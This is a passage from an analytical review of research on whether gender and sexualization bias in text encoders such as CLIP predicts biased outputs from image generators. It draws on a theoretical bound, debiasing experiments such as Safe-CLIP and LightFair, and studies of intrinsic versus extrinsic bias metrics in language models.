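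The proof starts with the prompts "nurse" and "woman nurse", whose embeddings lie δ apart. By the first assumption, the denoiser's outputs for them never differ by more than Lδ. A known result about diffusion models adds up the squares of these differences over the whole process, which has length T, and so limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

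$$\mathrm{KL} \le \int_0^T (L\delta)^2\,dt = T L^2 \delta^2$$

Pinsker's inequality, a standard theorem, converts this into a limit on the total variation distance (TV), which is 0 if two distributions of images are identical and 1 if they have no overlap:

$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}} \le \sqrt{T}\,L\,\delta$$

So if δ is at most ε/(√T L), the images for "nurse" and "woman nurse" differ by at most ε. The second assumption puts the images for "man nurse" and "woman nurse" at least 1 − ε apart, so those for "nurse" and "man nurse" are at least 1 − 2ε apart. With ε = 0.1, the images for "nurse" overlap at least 90% with those for "woman nurse" and at most 20% with those for "man nurse". This argument does not refer to the training data.

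Kuchlous and colleagues call the required closeness "an extremely strong requirement", and the limit on TV lets us calculate how strong it is. The limit applies to any two prompts, including "man nurse" and "woman nurse". Because the images for these two prompts differ by at least 1 − ε, their embeddings must be at least (1 − ε)/(√T L) apart. "Nurse" must be within ε/(√T L) of "woman nurse", which is at most ε/(1 − ε) of the distance between "man nurse" and "woman nurse", or one ninth of it when ε = 0.1.

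CLIP's embeddings are far from meeting this condition. Kuchlous and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.973 between "nurse" and its female version and 0.951 between "nurse" and its male version. For vectors of length 1, the distance is √(2 − 2cos), so "nurse" is 0.23 from its female version and 0.31 from its male version. By the triangle inequality, the two gendered prompts are at most 0.55 apart. "Nurse" would have to be within a ninth of that distance, or 0.06, of its female version, but it is almost four times as far away. By the same calculation, all twelve occupations they measured are more than three times too far from the nearer gendered version.

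The theorem proves that bias in the embeddings must carry through to the images in an extreme case, but CLIP isn't that case, at least for these occupations. For less similar prompts, the theorem only limits how much the images can differ, and the limit soon becomes too loose to be useful. It does not imply that a moderate bias in the embeddings causes a moderate bias in the images.

To apply the theorem to sexualization, one would check whether "a photo of a woman" is very close to an explicitly sexualized version of the same prompt, and whether the corresponding prompts for men are further apart. The effect size d doesn't measure these distances, so an encoder could have a high d even if its ordinary and sexualized prompts are far apart.

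### A generator trained on balanced images

In Stable Diffusion, bias in the images could match bias in the embeddings because the training images were unbalanced, rather than because of the encoder. Kuchlous and colleagues ruled this out by training a small diffusion model from scratch on equal numbers of men and women. They generated 36,000 training images with Stable Diffusion, 6,000 of each gender for nurses, philosophers and people in general. To limit other differences, they asked for white people with black hair in every image and used the same clothing and setting for both genders within each category.

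The bias came from the text embeddings. The researchers used word vectors trained on news articles instead of CLIP, and in these vectors "nurse" is closer to "woman" and "philosopher" closer to "man". Each training image came with several words, such as "woman", "nurse" and "person" for a female nurse. "Nurse" appeared with as many men as women, but "woman" appeared only with women. A network that responds smoothly to its input will apply some of what it has learned for "woman" to nearby vectors, including the one for "nurse".

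They generated 170 images for each word, and two reviewers sorted the usable ones by gender.

| Word | Cosine with "man" | Cosine with "woman" | Usable images | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.255 | 0.441 | 109 | 59.6% |
| person | 0.534 | 0.547 | 139 | 50.4% |
| philosopher | 0.290 | 0.176 | 130 | 44.6% |

The shares follow the order that the embeddings predict, but the samples are small. The share for philosophers is 1.2 standard errors below one half, so it could easily be due to chance. The share for nurses is 2.0 standard errors above one half, which is borderline. The difference of 15 percentage points between nurses and philosophers is more convincing, with a z-score of about 2.3 and a 95% interval from about 2 to 28 points.

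The result is less certain than this interval suggests. The reviewers discarded 61 of the 170 nurse images because of low quality, unclear gender or the wrong occupation. The remaining images show 65 women and 44 men, so a modest tendency to discard more men than women could have produced the difference. The researchers also seem to have trained only one model, and another training run might have given somewhat different shares.

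Even so, this is the best evidence that biased embeddings alone can skew a generator's images, because the training images were balanced. But the effect was modest. The shares of women and men among the nurse images differed by about 19 percentage points. *LightFair* (2025), a paper on reducing bias in text encoders, reports an average gap of 73 points across occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The two models differ too much for an exact comparison, but the small model's results are no reason to think that embeddings account for most of the bias in the large one.

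### Evidence across prompts

If bias carries through, prompts with a stronger gender association should produce images with a more uneven balance of men and women. Kuchlous and colleagues tested this for 146 professions, using portraits that other researchers had generated with Stable Diffusion 2.1. For each profession, they compared how close the embedding of its name was to the embeddings of the same name with "man" and with "woman" added. They found what they call a mild correlation between this score and the share of men in the images. A sample of 146 professions is large enough to reliably detect a correlation of about 0.23.

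The researchers used CLIP to sort the images into men and women, which could itself create a correlation. In one of their own tests, they used CLIP to score how well photographs of medical staff matched the word "nurse". The women's pictures scored 0.833 on average and the men's 0.772. In CLIP, then, images that look like a nurse also tend to look female, so CLIP may label a nurse of ambiguous gender as a woman.

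CLIP's bias could also reach the images through evaluation, because developers often use CLIP to check how well a generator follows its prompts. Based on the same scores, a generator that showed only female nurses would get 0.833, while one that showed equal numbers of women and men would get about 0.803. A developer who picked the generator with the higher score would pick the more biased one, even if neither generator used CLIP to read prompts.

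*LightFair* used Stable Diffusion to generate 500 images for each of 80 occupations and determined gender with a separate classifier rather than CLIP. The standard error of each occupation's gender share is therefore at most about 2 percentage points. The paper also compared the distances from each prompt's embedding to the average embeddings of male and female images. Occupations with a larger difference between the two distances tended to have larger gender gaps in their images. The paper calls this a clear trend and plots it, but doesn't give a correlation coefficient with the plot.

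This is the most extensive prompt-level evidence for the view, though the score is not purely intrinsic. The generator produced the male and female images, so the score partly depends on how it draws men and women in each occupation. Both measures also ignore the direction of the bias, so an occupation whose embedding leans female but whose images mostly show men would still fit the trend if both biases were strong.

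*LightFair* also includes a proof that equal distances in the embedding space lead to equal shares in the images. It assumes that the probability of each gender depends on the distance d between the prompt and that gender's encoding, according to

$$P(\text{gender} \mid \text{prompt}) \propto e^{-d^2/2\rho^2}$$

where ρ is a constant. Under this assumption, equal distances obviously mean equal probabilities. Whether a real denoiser behaves this way is the very question at issue, so the proof adds little to the measurements.

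For video, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRT2V*, measured how strongly CLIP's embeddings of 16 occupations lean male or female. They then used gender-neutral prompts to generate 100 videos for each of four of these occupations. CEOs and doctors were mostly men, and nurses and teachers were mostly women, as the embeddings predicted. The researchers write that the outputs "closely track" the scores, but they report no correlation coefficient. A coefficient would be of little use with four occupations, since only a correlation of about 0.99 would be reliably detectable. Generating videos for the other twelve occupations too would have tested the claim much better.

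### Cases in which the text and the images disagree

In *T2IAT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) adapted the association test to generated images. For each occupation, they used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to make 100 neutral, 100 masculine and 100 feminine images. An occupation's score is the average similarity of its neutral images to the masculine ones minus their average similarity to the feminine ones. They also calculated a similar score from the text embeddings and compared the two scores for a few occupations.

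For most occupations, the images had a stronger gender association than the text. "Chef" was an exception, leaning female in the text and male in the images. "Computer programmer" may be another. Its score went from −0.0039 in the text to 0.0186 in the images, which Wang and colleagues call amplification. But in their image results, negative scores mean a female association and positive scores a male one. If the signs mean the same for text, the association for programmers also changed from female to male.

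Reversals like these are a bigger problem for prediction than amplification. If the denoiser doubled every bias, the embedding scores would still rank the prompts correctly. But the score predicts the wrong direction for any prompt whose bias is reversed.

However, the mismatch may come partly from the score. In the measurements by Kuchlous and colleagues, CLIP's text embedding of "chef" was closer to the male version (0.954) than to the female one (0.918), which agrees with the images in *T2IAT*. The two teams used different wording and possibly different versions of CLIP. If such choices can change the direction of the score for the same occupation, a mismatch with the images doesn't necessarily mean that the encoder's bias had no effect on the denoiser. Anyone using the score for prediction would then have to match the encoder and the wording to those of the generator.

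The evidence for amplification is also weaker than it looks. *T2IAT* and *LightFair* both found larger differences in cosine similarity between images than between texts, but the two kinds of similarity can have different ranges. Kuchlous and colleagues found that every occupation had a similarity between 0.91 and 0.98 to both gendered versions of its name, which leaves little room for a difference. A larger difference between images may therefore reflect a wider range rather than a stronger bias. *T2IAT* also used CLIP to compare the images, and warns that CLIP may have added its own biases.

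### Image retrieval

The highest correlations between embedding scores and outputs come from image retrieval, in which a model finds the stored images that best match a text, or the texts that best match an image. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) studied retrieval with two CLIP models and BLIP-2, another model that embeds images and text. Across 114 analyses, the correlation between the association score and the retrieval result averaged 0.83.

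In one experiment, they used 1,000 portraits of Black women that they had made by blending photographs from a research database. For each portrait, they calculated the single-target association score with the 25 most pleasant and 25 most unpleasant words in a dictionary of 20,000. They also put each dictionary word in a neutral sentence, retrieved the 500 words closest to the portrait, and averaged human ratings of how pleasant those words are. They then correlated the association scores with the average ratings over the 1,000 portraits and repeated the procedure for other groups.

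Unlike a comparison of women with men, this design rules out differences between groups as the source of the correlations, because the researchers calculated each one within a single group. Of the 114 analyses, 42 are baselines that test, for instance, whether pleasant images retrieve pleasant words. The result does not depend on the baselines, because the correlations in the four experiments on bias averaged 0.78, 0.78, 0.81 and 0.91.

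However, one would expect a high correlation from this procedure whatever biases the model had learned, because retrieval ranks its results by the same cosine similarity that the association test uses. If a portrait's embedding moves closer to pleasant words, its association score rises and those words move up in the ranking. The retrievable words also include those used in the test.

Ghate and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that the relationship is "not trivial" because its strength varies between groups. When they used descriptions of people to retrieve images, for example, the correlation for BLIP-2 was 0.86 for White women but 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for Black men. They suggest that groups with less training data have less consistent representations.

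The reply shows that the procedure doesn't guarantee a perfect correlation, but that was not the main concern. The test averages over 50 words while retrieval selects the closest 500 from thousands, so their results can differ somewhat even though both use the same cosines. The retrieval results are therefore a better guide to VQGAN-CLIP than to Stable Diffusion, whose denoiser doesn't rank anything by cosine similarity. Ghate and colleagues say that their design doesn't fully establish causality, and they leave image generation to future research.

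### Changing the encoder to reduce gender bias

Changing the encoder and leaving the denoiser alone tests the view more directly. *LightFair* fine-tuned Stable Diffusion's text encoder until the embedding of a neutral prompt, such as one about a doctor, was about equally far from the average male and the average female image. It used the original encoder for the first quarter of denoising and the fine-tuned one for the rest, because an earlier switch made the images worse.

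Altering the association in the encoder clearly changed the output for these prompts. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average gap between the shares of men and women fell from 0.73 to 0.30. For a single occupation, this would mean going from about an 87/13 split to a 65/35 split. In version 2.1, the gap fell from 0.85 to 0.33. The images also matched their prompts slightly better than before, as measured by CLIP, so the change can't simply have ruined them.

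The main tests used a fixed template, "Photo portrait of a/an {occupation}, a person". The altered encoder had a much smaller effect with less uniform prompts, so a developer who tested only the template would greatly overestimate it. With 30 occupation-related prompts from a collection of web captions, the gap in version 1.5 fell only from 0.61 to 0.48. With prompts for two people, the gap in version 2.1 fell from 0.65 to 0.54.

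These results also don't prove that the bias came from the encoder, only that the denoiser responds to gender in the embedding. If the encoder were neutral and the denoiser drew most nurses as women because of its training images, one could still get more male nurses by moving the prompt's embedding towards "male nurse", just as a user can by typing the word "male".

This matters particularly for Zhong and colleagues, who make their corrected embedding by mixing the embeddings of explicitly male and female prompts. They applied it to Open-Sora, a video generator that uses both CLIP and T5, a text encoder trained without images. Human raters judged that every original CEO video showed a man and that about 99% of the nurses were women. After the correction, the larger gender's share was about 79% for CEOs and 71% for nurses. These percentages are converted from the paper's measure of divergence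 from an even split. With 60 videos per occupation, the improvement is well beyond what chance would produce.

Other changes to the embeddings had less effect. FairImagen, a method that removes gender information from the prompt's embedding, did not change the imbalance in videos of CEOs and had only a small effect on videos of nurses. Correcting T5 instead of CLIP did not help, and correcting both encoders was no better than correcting T5 alone. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the generator is very sensitive to small changes in T5's token embeddings. A less biased embedding does not necessarily lead to less biased output.

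### Changing the encoder to reduce sexual content

In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) made the best-known attempt to do something similar for sexual content. They fine-tuned ViT-L/14, the CLIP model in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so that a sexual or violent text would get nearly the same embedding as a harmless text about the same scene. They then put the new text encoder into Stable Diffusion without changing the denoiser.

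To train the encoder, the researchers needed harmless and unsafe versions of the same content. They fine-tuned a language model on 100 hand-picked pairs of sentences and used it to rewrite ordinary image captions to include nudity, violence or other unsafe content. An image generator then produced matching unsafe pictures. The resulting dataset, ViSU, contains 165,000 sets, each with a harmless caption and picture and their unsafe counterparts. Training pulls the unsafe embeddings towards the harmless ones while keeping the harmless embeddings where they were.

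Poppi and colleagues tested the generator on prompts from ViSU and from I2P, a collection of user-written prompts grouped by type of inappropriate content. They made five images per prompt and checked them with two classifiers, one for nudity and one for inappropriate content in general. The table gives the share of images flagged for prompts in the sexual category. It also includes results for Safe Latent Diffusion, a method that steers the denoising process away from a list of unsafe concepts.

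| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | I2P, sexual prompts | ViSU, sexual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.8% | 24.4% |
| With Safe-CLIP | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| With Safe Latent Diffusion (strongest setting) | 7.8% | 7.2% |
| With both | 8.2% | 1.7% |

Safe-CLIP reduced the rate by 83% on ViSU but only by 36% on I2P. The researchers had trained it on prompts like ViSU's, so it should do better there. On I2P, steering the denoising process with Safe Latent Diffusion worked much better than changing the encoder. Combining the two brought no further improvement, which may be because Safe Latent Diffusion uses the text encoder to represent the concepts it avoids, and Safe-CLIP turns these into something harmless.

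On prompts like those it was trained for, Safe-CLIP had about the same effect on generation as on retrieval. When Poppi and colleagues used sexual texts from ViSU to search a mixture of nude photographs and harmless images, Safe-CLIP lowered the share of searches whose top result was a nude photograph from 57.1% to 8.4%, an 85% reduction. The reduction for generated images was similar, at 83%, which gives some support to the carry-through view because it suggests that the denoiser did not cancel much of the change. But the retrieval test also used an altered image encoder, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

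These results are weak evidence about sexualized images from ordinary prompts. The ViSU prompts are mostly explicit. GPT-3.5, a language model, classified 79% of the dataset's unsafe texts as unsuitable for work. It classified only 14% of I2P's prompts that way, though another classifier flagged 53%. Many I2P prompts may therefore sound fairly innocent, but I2P was assembled to study inappropriate images, so its prompts aren't a sample of ordinary ones either. The results also don't separate women from men.

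Safe-CLIP's training objective keeps the embeddings of harmless texts close to the originals. If it works as intended, "a photo of a nurse" gets almost the same embedding from Safe-CLIP as from CLIP, so the denoiser should produce sexualized images of the nurse about as often as it does with CLIP. A test of whether bias in the embeddings carries through to the image would have to change the embeddings of ordinary prompts, as *LightFair* does for gender, and then count sexualized outputs for women and men.

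A newer method has the same limitation. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) argue in *SafeR-CLIP* that methods like Safe-CLIP make CLIP less accurate on other tasks because they force each unsafe concept towards one fixed harmless counterpart. Their method redirects each unsafe concept to the closest harmless alternative instead, which recovers up to 8.0% of accuracy in classifying images without task-specific training. This makes a safer encoder more practical, but the method still targets unsafe inputs and is meant to leave ordinary prompts unchanged.

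## The view that embedding scores say little about outputs: the evidence from language models

Language-model researchers have studied other biases with the kind of experiment that is missing for sexualized images. They measure bias in the embeddings of many models, build an application on each model, measure the application's bias, and calculate the correlation between the two measurements. The correlations were mostly weak, and many researchers concluded that an embedding score is a poor guide to an application's behavior.

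Someone who applied this view to image generators would accept that CLIP associates women with sex and that generators sexualize women. But they would not take a low association score as a reason to expect a harmless generator, or try to make a generator harmless by lowering the score.

### Hundreds of models and no reliable correlation

Much of the scepticism goes back to *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, by Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020). They counted 34 recent conference papers that used the association test or its sentence version, but knew of no research confirming that less biased embeddings make an application less biased, so they tested this.

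They trained English and Spanish word embeddings with two algorithms, word2vec and fastText. FastText builds a word's vector partly from the letter sequences in it. They then used the English embeddings in a coreference system and the embeddings for both languages in hate speech detectors. A coreference system works out whom a pronoun refers to, for example whether "he" in a sentence about a physician and a secretary means the physician. The detectors label tweets as hateful or not. In each case they trained a standard neural network on top of the embeddings, which they kept frozen.

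The researchers varied the bias in the embeddings in two ways. First, they changed the training text. Removing some sentences about female housekeepers makes the embeddings less stereotyped, and removing some about female analysts makes them more so. Second, they changed the finished vectors, for instance by moving "she" closer to "analyst" and further from "housekeeper", or the reverse. After each change, they recalculated the effect size d, retrained the application and measured the gap between groups in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds).

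Over hundreds of trained models, the researchers found no correlation that held across tasks, languages and algorithms. The clearest was a moderate positive correlation in coreference with word2vec, which disappeared with fastText. English hate speech detection showed no overall correlation, but the correlation for recall was positive when they had moved the vectors and negative when they had changed the training text. The Spanish detectors showed no positive correlation except in one narrow condition, which the researchers attributed to noise.

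Even the direction of an application's bias could depend on the embedding algorithm. The precision of English hate speech detectors built on unaltered fastText embeddings was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women, but with unaltered word2vec embeddings it was 4 points lower.

This study's design is relevant to image generators because Stable Diffusion also feeds frozen embeddings into a separately trained network. If the correlation is unreliable in that arrangement, freezing an encoder may not preserve the link between its score and the output. However, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested only classification. They mention concurrent research on open-ended text generation, in which the embedding layer had a stronger effect on gender bias than any other layer.

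### Newer models and fine-tuning

Word2vec gives each word one fixed vector. Newer language models such as BERT and GPT-2, like CLIP's text encoder, compute a separate vector for each occurrence of a word, depending on its context. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared 19 of these newer language models in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*. Their intrinsic measures included an association test adapted to such embeddings and a measure of how much mentioning a group raises the probability of words like "happy". For the extrinsic measures, they fine-tuned the models (trained them further on examples of the task) to detect toxic comments and hate speech. They also had the models complete sentences from Wikipedia, without fine-tuning, and scored the results for toxicity and sentiment.

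Correlating each of these two intrinsic measures with each of the four extrinsic measures, separately for gender, race and religion, gives 24 correlations. They range from −0.58 to 0.73 and average about 0.01. Fine-tuning can't fully explain the low average, because the 12 correlations for generated text also average about 0.01.

By the formula for statistical power given earlier, a comparison across all 19 models can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or stronger. For the 12 models that could generate text, the threshold is about 0.73. Any single comparison could therefore have missed a true correlation of 0.5. But if correlations of that size were typical, the 24 estimates would be unlikely to average zero.

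Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested the effect of changing the bias in a single model, RoBERTa. They fine-tuned it to recognize people's occupations from over 400,000 online biographies, and to recognize toxic comments among almost 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they added random noise to the model's embeddings, removed the directions that carry gender bias, or replaced all its trained weights with random ones.

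The alterations greatly changed the intrinsic scores, which are calculated from the probabilities the model gives to words, but had little effect on the classifiers. With or without debiasing, the occupation classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". Even after debiasing at fifty times the standard strength, the classifier's biases for the 28 occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the unaltered version.

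In the unaltered model, the intrinsic scores correlated with the classifiers' biases, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxicity, but in a regression the fine-tuning data explained most of the correlation. For occupations, a change in intrinsic bias as large as the one debiasing produced for nurses corresponded to only a 0.5% change in the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates, while a 10% increase in the share of women's biographies corresponded to a 6.5% change. The contrast was smaller for toxicity, where a one standard deviation increase in intrinsic bias corresponded to 3.7% more false alarms and a 10% increase in toxic mentions of a group corresponded to 6.3% more.

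Pretraining still affected the classifier's biases in a way that the scores did not measure. Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned certain groups from the toxicity data, and the classifier's biases against those groups hardly changed (the correlation with the original biases was 0.93). When they did the same with a model that started from random weights, the original pattern of bias disappeared. A bias learned in pretraining can therefore reach the output even if the intrinsic score predicts little. This is compatible with the sceptical view, which concerns how well the scores predict outputs, not whether embeddings are harmless.

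Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) ran the study in this group that is closest to CLIP. In *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, they tested three models that process images and text together, LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP. To measure intrinsic bias, they hid the gendered words in image captions and recorded which ones a model filled in. They also made less gendered versions of the models by training them a little longer on captions with neutral wording, such as "a person walking their dog". They then fine-tuned all versions to answer questions about images and to retrieve images and captions.

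The extra training changed the models' measured intrinsic bias but had no consistent effect on gender bias in their answers. On one set of questions, the bias decreased in ALBEF and increased in BLIP. With gender-neutral queries, all models retrieved about twice as many pictures of men as of women, whatever their intrinsic bias. Part of this imbalance was already in the validation images, which included 345 of men and 207 of women. Cabello and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of bias are independent.

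This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The intrinsic measure captures how the things mentioned in a caption affect the gender a model predicts, whereas the question-answering measure captures how a person's gender affects the answer. A model could change on one measure and not the other. Most of the results also come from a single training run per model. The researchers left for future work any tests of models with a frozen language model, which would have been more like Stable Diffusion.

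### Scores that disagree with one another

An embedding score that changes with details that should be irrelevant can hardly predict an output. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, looked for this problem in tests of gender and professions. Researchers usually get a word's embedding from a model like BERT by putting the word into a template sentence meant to add no meaning, such as "This is the ...". Delobelle and colleagues drew 20 random sets of ten professions for each gender stereotype and scored them with nine of these templates. If the templates were neutral, the sets should have ranked in much the same order with each one.

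Many correlations between the templates' scores were weak, and some were negative. "There is the ..." and "The ... is there" contain the same words, yet their scores were slightly negatively correlated. These results came from a single vector for the whole sentence. The templates agreed more when the researchers used the vector of the profession or gendered word.

Delobelle and colleagues also fine-tuned five language models on biographies and compared the resulting bias with several intrinsic measures. A variant of the association test that uses the word's own vector correlated strongly with that bias, but other measures did not. This is weak support for the variant, because with only five models a correlation must be about 0.96 to be reliably detectable. The evidence that intrinsic measures disagree with one another is much stronger. Delobelle and colleagues advise researchers to prefer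 measures that don't use embeddings directly, and to test applications as well.

### Measuring the same bias on both sides

A low correlation is weak evidence against embedding scores if the two measures concern different biases. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues considered their association tests a close match for coreference because both use common career words. But one of the tests compares mathematics with art, while the coreference sentences are about jobs. An embedding may be more stereotyped about school subjects than about physicians and secretaries.

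In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) showed that the text used to compute an intrinsic score can greatly change how well it predicts bias in a model's outputs. They tested several versions of a RoBERTa classifier that predicts occupations from biographies, some trained on data with less gender imbalance or without gendered words. Their intrinsic score measured how easily one can extract a person's gender from the classifier's internal vectors. The score explained 57% of the variance in the classifiers' bias when measured on biographies (r² = 0.567), but 2.5% for the same classifiers and outputs when measured on sentences from WinoBias, a test set for coreference (r² = 0.025).

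The correlation r drops from about 0.75 to 0.16, so measuring the embeddings on the wrong text can hide a strong relationship. But the score is not an association test, and it comes from the models after fine-tuning, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a well-matched association test on the original encoder would have worked.

Orgad and Belinkov found that measures of output can be just as fragile. In their original test set, the gap in precision between women and men tended to be larger for occupations with more women, with a correlation of 0.71. After they balanced the test set by gender, the correlation was −0.89.

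Cao and colleagues had also tried to match their association test more closely to the outputs. The test measured closeness to pleasant and unpleasant words, but several of the outputs concerned toxicity, so they replaced these words with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic ones from a dataset of online comments. The correlation with the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender and from 0.19 to 0.56 for religion, and stayed at 0.41 for race. The corresponding correlations for the fine-tuned classifiers average only 0.27. This suggests that matching helps more when the model has not been retrained, but there are too few models to be sure.

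*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) re-analyzes the 2020 study and is the most thorough test of matching. Katô and Miyao used the same two algorithms and the same English applications, and made 45 versions of the embeddings. They calculated the association scores once with the words of the standard tests and once with words from the application's evaluation data. For coreference, the matched words were "he", "she" and the stereotypically male and female jobs in the test sentences. For hate speech, they added a comparison by race.

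| Words in the association test | Correlation for coreference | Correlation for hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| From the standard tests | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Matched to the application | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.23 to 0.33 |

Matching turned almost no correlation into a very strong one for coreference but made little difference for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that the results differ because coreference depends on which job the system links to a pronoun, which is close to what an association test measures, whereas a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. They could not confirm this.

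The improvement for coreference may be partly due to Katô and Miyao using the matched words both to measure the bias and to alter it. Moving "he" and "she" relative to "physician" changes the score and also the vectors that the coreference system relies on. In the comparison with standard words, they moved vectors for subjects like mathematics and art, so bias about jobs had less reason to change. Deliberate alterations also create a wider range of bias than is likely among encoders in actual use, and a wider range tends to increase a correlation.

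Despite the strong correlation, a low association score doesn't guarantee unbiased outputs. Embeddings with an association score of zero still led to a gap of about 0.1 in the coreference system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Katô and Miyao therefore advise against replacing tests of the application with tests of the embeddings.

### How noise hides a correlation

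Besides measuring the wrong thing, a score can measure the right thing badly. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between models, rather than noise from the choice of words, pictures or random seeds. One can estimate it by measuring the same models with two equivalent versions of a test and correlating the results. If the noise in the two measures is independent, the correlation one should expect to observe is

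$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

If the true correlation between encoders' sexual associations and the sexualization of images is 0.5, and the reliability is 0.6 for the association test and 0.7 for the measure of sexualization, the expected observed correlation is 0.5 × √0.42, or about 0.32. With these reliabilities, even a perfect correlation would be observed as about 0.65. A study of 19 models would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding the correlation of 0.32 significant, and it would need 73 models to reach the usual 80% chance.

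By this standard, the templates that Delobelle and colleagues compared are versions of one test with low reliability. The sexual-association test for CLIP may have the same problem. In the data of Wolfe and colleagues, the correlations between its three versions average only 0.09 across the nine CLIP models. Nine models are too few for a good estimate, but if the reliability were about 0.1, a true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as 0.13, assuming the same measure of sexualization as before. Random errors by NSFW classifiers would reduce the measured correlation further.

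Noise doesn't explain every null result, however. Apart from sampling error, an observed correlation can't be higher than the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Katô and Miyao found a correlation of 0.91 for coreference, which implies a product of at least 0.83, so both measures must have been quite reliable in that experiment. Their weak correlations for hate speech must have a cause other than noise, unless the measurements there were much noisier.

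Noise is also easier to fix than a mismatch between the bias a test measures and the bias of interest. If a test has a reliability of 0.6, averaging four equivalent versions of it raises the reliability to about 0.86. If the test measures the wrong bias, averaging makes the measurement more precise but doesn't correct the mismatch.

### Large language models

Scepticism about intrinsic measures is still common. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025), for example, says they are insufficient for understanding how bias will appear in outputs, and suggests that extrinsic measures may better predict harm in specific tasks. But some newer studies of large language models have found strong connections between intrinsic measures and bias in outputs. These models are easier to use without fine-tuning, because a user can describe the task in a prompt.

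Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families on the WinoBias sentences. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model took "he" than "she" to refer to the person in that occupation. They did this first by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the two possible continuations, which they call intrinsic bias, and then by asking it a multiple-choice question. The two measures correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. The correlation was at least 0.99 for socioeconomic bias, but as low as 0.42 for nationality bias.

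These figures contradict the older ones less directly than it may seem. Both measurements concern the same unchanged model's choices about the same sentences, on the same scale, and neither uses embeddings, so a high correlation is much less surprising than it would be between cosine similarities and pictures. Sivakumar and colleagues also say they make no claims about causation.

Their results do show that a score can predict the pattern of bias without predicting its size. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% when the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, but the same occupations remained the most biased. If image generators were similar, a score might show which prompts are most likely to produce sexualized images, but not how often they do.

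Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, retrained three language models to give more equal probabilities to "women" and "men" as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty paying back a loan. They then used the models to make predictions from data on credit, employment and income. In some experiments they fine-tuned the models for these tasks, and in others they only used them to extract features for a separate classifier. In most settings, the models with less intrinsic bias also made fairer predictions. The questions and the predictions both concerned people's economic situation, so they matched more closely than in many earlier studies.

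*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) had already reported promising results with fine-tuned models for hate speech, toxicity, occupations and coreference. The researchers trained a model to be less biased in one or more tasks, then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned it on another task without further debiasing. This may have worked better than the interventions by Steed and colleagues, which mainly edited the model's embeddings, because it changed how the model performs a task.

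Research on large language models has weakened the general claim that intrinsic bias is irrelevant to outputs. It gives less support to association tests, because the studies that found a link measured bias by word probabilities. Embedding scores still predict outputs best when the test closely matches the application, and even then the correlation can be near zero, as in hate speech detection.

### How much of this applies to image generators

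How well embedding bias predicts an application's outputs should depend on how the application uses its encoder. Image retrieval uses the embeddings unchanged, which helps explain the high correlations that Ghate and colleagues found. Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so the application no longer uses the embeddings that were tested. Stable Diffusion lies between these cases because it keeps CLIP's text encoder frozen, but its large denoiser learns how to use the embeddings from its own set of captioned images.

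Freezing the encoder removes one reason for a low correlation, because researchers can test the same encoder that reads the user's prompt. But the denoiser can still learn other biases or ignore some of those in the embeddings. The studies by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues and by Katô and Miyao have the most similar arrangement, a network trained on frozen embeddings, and their correlations range from moderately negative to 0.91. So knowing that an encoder is frozen tells us little about whether its score will predict the images. The networks in those studies were also simple compared with a denoiser, which has far more capacity to learn its own associations.

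Most of the null results come from classification, and generation may leave more room for bias. A classifier learns from labelled examples, and relying on a stereotype lowers its accuracy whenever the stereotype is wrong. But an ordinary prompt such as "a photo of a nurse" doesn't specify how much skin to show, so the generator has to supply that detail. Sivakumar and colleagues found a similar difference in language models. When they switched Llama 3 8B to multiple-choice questions, its bias dropped from 28% to 7% on sentences with a right answer but stayed almost the same on ambiguous ones, at 46% and 49%. Falcon 40B showed a similar pattern, but in Llama 3 70B the bias fell by more than half on both kinds of sentence.

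Association tests for image generators also need to match the outputs they are compared with, and those in existing research don't. Wolfe and colleagues ran their association tests on photographs of adults, not on the prompts they later gave to the generators. A matched test would use the prompts themselves as targets, such as "a photo of a nurse", and its attributes would describe what the judges of the images count as sexualized, such as a person in underwear as opposed to a person in everyday clothes. Until someone runs such a test, a low correlation for image generators would be hard to interpret.

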